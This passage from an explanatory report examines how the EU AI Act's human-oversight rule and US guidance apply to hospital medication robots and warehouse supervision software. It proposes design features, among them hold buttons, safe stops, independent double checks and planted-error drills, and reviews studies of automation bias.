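| AI that recommends doses, if it is a medical device needing outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| AI in a packing or delivery robot classed as machinery | Comparable rules through machinery law | Due by 2 August 2028 |
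| Machine or program without AI | Not covered | None |

The EU postponed the dates mainly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, three were available as drafts and most others were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

Even in 2028, Article 14 may not apply in full to medical devices. The amended Act allows the EU to limit the article where device law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Older models may also be exempt. Cooley explains that a maker that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design.

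*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a system has a real human fallback. A hospital buying a robot now could therefore write the features it wants into the purchase contract.

Europe requires human oversight of risky systems, while US law encourages it by offering lighter rules to software that a professional can check. Software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration explains this in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Under the revised guidance, the agency also tolerates software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A robot that advises patients directly would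 not qualify for the exemption, because patients are not health professionals.

### From the law to the machine

Article 14 does not prescribe particular features. The table gives one way to turn it into a design for each kind of robot.

| Requirement | Ward robot | Robot supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding its limits | A history of the order, and a list of what the robot does not check | The records behind each instruction, and a list of what the sensors can't detect |
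| Awareness of automation bias | The nurse enters the dose she expects before seeing the robot's | The manager judges the worker's explanation before seeing the recommended penalty |
| Reading the output correctly | "Matches the order" instead of "Correct dose" | "Scanner inactive for 39 minutes" instead of "Off task" |
| Deciding not to use it | A hold button and a named person who answers | The same, for the worker as well as the manager |
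| Stopping it | The robot parks, and staff can open the drawers | The program sends no instructions or warnings until a person takes over |

The order history would help most when a dose changes after packing. In the earlier example, the nurse would see that the robot packed the bag at 08:00 and the doctor halved the dose at 11:00. The history should also show the usual dose and the reason for a change, as in the notice for patients. With a note that the robot does not count tablets, the nurse would know to count them herself.

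For the worker with the jammed conveyor, the history would show which scanner readings produced the 39 minutes, with a note that the program has no data from the conveyor. This is more useful than a general warning that the system can make mistakes, because the manager would then know to check the maintenance log.

### Uncertainty displays and explanations

A robot could also show how certain it is. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists, who decided whether the tablets in a photograph of a filled bottle matched a reference picture. Each judged 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. For half the pharmacists, the AI only marked whether features such as colour and shape matched. The others also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy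 from 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes.

| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | Plain AI | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display protected pharmacists when the AI approved a wrong drug. But each pharmacist met only two such bottles, so the percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the display and 23 out of 30 without it. If we treat every decision as independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four, so this is close to a null result for the error that matters most. The display also increased the pharmacists' trust in the AI,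 which would be a drawback if it did not help them catch more of its mistakes.

The display also led pharmacists to reject more correctly filled bottles. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong drug and the AI is right 98.5% of the time. At the rates in the experiment, pharmacists with the display would catch about four more wrong drugs than those with the plain AI, but they would also reject about 490 more correct ones. The number of extra rejections may be lower in practice, since pharmacists would probably doubt a more accurate AI less often. A hospital might still accept the extra rejections for chemotherapy, but is unlikely to accept them for all vitamin tablets.

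An uncertainty display also covers only the question the machine is answering. In San Francisco, a camera could have identified all 38½ tablets as Septra with near certainty, but that would not have shown whether the boy needed them. A ward robot should therefore display the specific claim its confidence applies to, such as "This is a 10 mg tablet", and never a general safety score.

Explanations have not helped much either. In the trial of 457 hospital clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, mentioned earlier, biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations were coloured areas on an X-ray, which are hard to check. An explanation such as "The dose doubled because blood pressure was 165 this morning" might work better, because a nurse can look up the blood pressure.

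### Deciding before seeing the advice

Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and awareness may not be enough. Physicians in the trial described earlier had been trained in AI literacy and still followed wrong advice. The EU has also softened its general rule on such training, and since July 2026 employers have only had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, not ensure that it is sufficient.

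*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Because this is a share of errors, not an error rate, it could be high even if the AI made the clinicians more accurate overall.

A possible remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. If the screen had shown the San Francisco nurse the boy's usual dose and asked how many tablets she expected, she would probably have entered one. The screen would then have shown that 38½ disagreed with her answer, and she would have had to resolve the difference before continuing.

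The evidence for this remedy is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two conflicting studies. Yin and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's advice after making their own judgement. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite with veterinary radiologists, who rarely revised their first judgement and so gained little from good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment described earlier, experts first judged each sample alone, but wrong advice still overturned some of their correct judgements.

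Kim and colleagues measured trust in their own experiment, in which fifty pharmacists checked pictures of tablets. The AI either gave its advice at the start or appeared only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. Trust changed by an average of 15.4 points out of 100 when the AI interrupted, compared with 5.9 points when it advised from the start. The comparison is uneven, because the AI interrupted only when it or the pharmacist was wrong, while the 5.9 includes all the times they agreed. Across all bottles, the averages were almost the same, at 5.4 for the AI that interrupted and 5.9 for the AI that advised from the start.

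A clearer result was that wrong advice changed trust by about 16 points and correct advice by about 3. Nurses could therefore quickly lose trust in a robot that interrupts them with false alarms, even when its alarms are real. Asking nurses to enter the expected dose seems sensible for a few dangerous drugs and for unusually large changes. If they had to do it for every tablet, they would probably start copying the number from the label.

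Before the program shows its recommended penalty, a warehouse manager could read the worker's explanation and record whether it seems believable. This would take very little time because managers already have to hear the explanation. It would also leave a record of how often managers changed their minds after seeing the penalty.

### A hold button and someone who answers

A hold suspends one dose or one instruction until a person decides. Anyone should be able to press the hold button without giving a reason, because a nurse may notice something is odd before she can say what. In the variants of Milgram's experiment compared earlier, far fewer people obeyed to the end when they could stop without confronting the experimenter. The pharmacist can ask for the reason afterwards, when nobody is under pressure to give the dose.

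The button should only withhold a medicine and must never make the robot release one, because that would be a bypass with the dangers seen at Vanderbilt.

Each hold should go to a named person who can see the order and has the authority to change or suspend it. On a ward, this could be the duty pharmacist, who would have five minutes to answer for an urgent dose and 15 for others. In a warehouse, it could be a shift supervisor, who would have ten minutes. As with patients' questions, if the person doesn't answer in time, the call should pass to someone else and the hold should stay in place. These times are suggestions, and the log would show whether staff can meet them.

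The person who wrote the order should not be the only one who can release the hold, because a doctor who has mistyped a dose may see the number she expects and confirm it. A pharmacist who asks "Yesterday it was 10, so why is it 20 today?" is more likely to find the mistake.

Hospitals also need a procedure for when the answer doesn't settle the doubt. Many teach a two-challenge rule, which is part of the US government's TeamSTEPPS training programme. Staff who get no proper response to a concern state it again, and go to someone more senior if that also fails. There is no point in repeating a concern to a robot, so pressing the button should count as the first challenge and talking to the pharmacist as the second. A nurse who is still worried should then be able to reach a senior doctor.

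Teaching people to speak up does not reliably make them do it. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop before or after a simulated operation. Those who had already attended spoke up no more than the others. The trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics in the simulation described earlier had also practised speaking up, but there was no untrained group to show whether it helped. A two-challenge rule is therefore worth having mainly because the person being challenged knows to expect a second challenge, and a hospital shouldn't rely on the rule without the button.

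Staff will use the button only if a mistaken hold has no bad consequences for them. Suppose a ward gives 300 doses a day and nurses hold 2% of them. At five minutes each, those six holds take up half an hour of a pharmacist's time. If one hold in 20 stops a wrong dose, the ward stops one about every three days. Most hospitals would consider that half hour worthwhile, even though 19 holds in 20 are mistaken. If a manager criticised nurses for the mistaken holds, they would soon stop making the correct ones too.

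The same protection matters more for a worker, who could lose pay or get a warning. The clock that measures time off task should stop when the worker presses hold. Employers will worry that people will press the button to rest, and some probably will. If the log shows that one person presses hold far more often than colleagues doing the same job, a supervisor should visit the workstation before assuming that the worker is idle, since the machine may be faulty.

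The log should record who held what, how long the answer took and what the person decided. Its main use is to find faults in the machine. Five holds on the same drug in a week may mean that a manufacturer has changed the tablet's colour, or that someone has loaded the wrong drug. A ward with no holds in a month also needs attention, because someone probably had a doubt about at least one of the 9,000 doses.

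### What happens while the machine is stopped

A robot that locks when it stops is not always in a safe state. If a drawer stays shut with a diabetic patient's insulin inside, the delay could harm her faster than many wrong doses would. Buyers should therefore ask the maker what happens to the patient or the work after each kind of stop.

| What someone stops | What the machine does | What people do |
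|---|---|---|
| One dose | Keeps that bag locked and delivers the rest | A nurse sees how long the dose can wait, and a doctor comes if there is no answer by then |
| The delivery robot | Parks clear of doors and beds, and lets staff open the drawers with a key | Nurses collect urgent doses first and use the ward's own stock if necessary |
| The packing robot | Sets aside the unfinished bag and prints a list of what it has packed | Pharmacy staff pack by hand, beginning with the doses due soonest |
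| One instruction to a worker | Withdraws the instruction and stops the clock | The worker returns to the previous task on full pay, unless that task is unsafe |
| The whole robot supervisor | Sends no instructions, ratings or warnings | A human supervisor assigns work from the last approved plan |

Packing medicines in advance makes it less disruptive to stop the packing robot. If the robot packs 24 hours of medicine at 08:00 and someone stops it at 10:00, the ward still has bags for the next 22 hours. Most patients would notice nothing, although staff would have to prepare new and changed orders by hand. Stopping the delivery robot would cause problems sooner, because a dose due in ten minutes may be inside it.

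Staff should practise these stops. A hospital that has used a packing robot for ten years may have few people left who can pack for a whole ward, and a warehouse may have supervisors who have never assigned the work themselves. If stopping the machine causes chaos, people will hesitate to stop it even when they should. An hour of manual work every few months would show whether staff can still manage without the machine.

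### Second checks and planted errors

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for checking whether a hiring system complies with the AI Act. One is whether more than one person oversees each case. Article 14 requires this only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For those systems, at least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing.

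Hospitals already require double checks for many medicines. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving about 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. When a double check was required, only about 1% of the checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. These checks were not associated with significantly fewer errors than a single check.

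The result is weak evidence about truly independent checks, because there were so few. For a dangerous drug, the robot could make the check independent by asking the second nurse to enter the dose from the order without seeing the first nurse's entry, then comparing the two. If the order itself is wrong, both nurses would copy the error, so at least one of them should also see the patient's usual dose and weight.

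Hospitals and employers can test whether these measures work by planting errors. A hospital can put dummy tablets in a bag that doesn't match the order and record whether the nurse presses hold. A pharmacist who knows about the drill must be there to take the bag before it reaches the patient. An employer can have the robot supervisor send someone to a workstation that is closed for repair and record whether the worker or the manager questions the instruction.

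Errors are easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors on a ward would make errors more common, but one a day among 300 doses would still be rare, so such drills probably can't do much to keep people alert to real errors.

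Drills are more useful as a measurement. If nurses caught the error in 24 of 30 drills, the hospital would know that the true rate was probably between 61% and 92%. That range is imprecise, but far better than assuming that nurses catch everything because a rule requires them to oversee the robot. Drills should cover different kinds of error, because nurses may catch nearly every medicine of the wrong colour but almost none of the wrong strength.

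### Does oversight only move the blame?

Ben Green, a US researcher on algorithms in government, is the best-known critic of rules like Article 14. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so oversight does not prevent the harm. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable, because a government can point to the human in charge and avoid asking whether it should use the system at all.

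Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with machines, calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. A nurse who gives a wrongly packed dose after the scanner has reported a match could easily end up in this position. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites both Green and Elish.

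*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, although studies have found that they do it poorly. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that too many people see oversight as a "panacea". In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between makers and users. A maker might satisfy the rule by warning about the bias in a manual, leaving the hospital to deal with it.

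In defence of the rule, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* emphasises that Article 14 requires someone who is able to override the system, not just someone who is present. If nobody can detect an error in time, a court or regulator could conclude that the maker has not met the requirement. This is a fair reading of "effectively overseen", but it will be hard to enforce until standards define what counts as effective.

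The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks and make the systems accurate, among other things. Article 14's oversight rule is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after makers have met those requirements. Green's objection is therefore stronger against a government that relies on oversight alone than against the Act as a whole. It would still apply to a hospital that accepted a poor robot because a nurse would be watching it.

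A third reply is that people oversee machines badly because of how others have arranged the work. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describes research that divides the conditions for effective oversight into the design of the system, the overseer and the surroundings. It also reports an argument that a system could count as a defective product if it makes oversight difficult. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as expert work that the screen has to support. The clinicians in Boston rejected most bad advice when they could easily check it, which gives this reply some support.

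Suing the maker over a defective product could shift some of the blame from the nurse back to the maker, but it only helps after someone has been harmed. The patient or the nurse would also have to show that the design was at fault, which would be difficult without records such as a log of holds and drills.

Green is right about errors that people cannot see. A hold button would not help a nurse who receives the mistaken 20 mg from the earlier example and knows nothing about the patient, because the tablet, the label and the order all match. The defenders are right about errors that leave a visible sign, such as a dose that has doubled without a reason. The features above help only by making more errors visible.

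Green proposes that an agency should have to show that people can oversee an algorithm effectively before using it. A hospital or warehouse could test this by planting errors. If nurses caught only 10 of 30 wrong drug strengths in a trial, the hospital should add a check that doesn't depend on them, or keep the robot away from drugs where a wrong strength is dangerous. The hospital would also have no good reason to discipline a nurse who later missed a real error of this kind.
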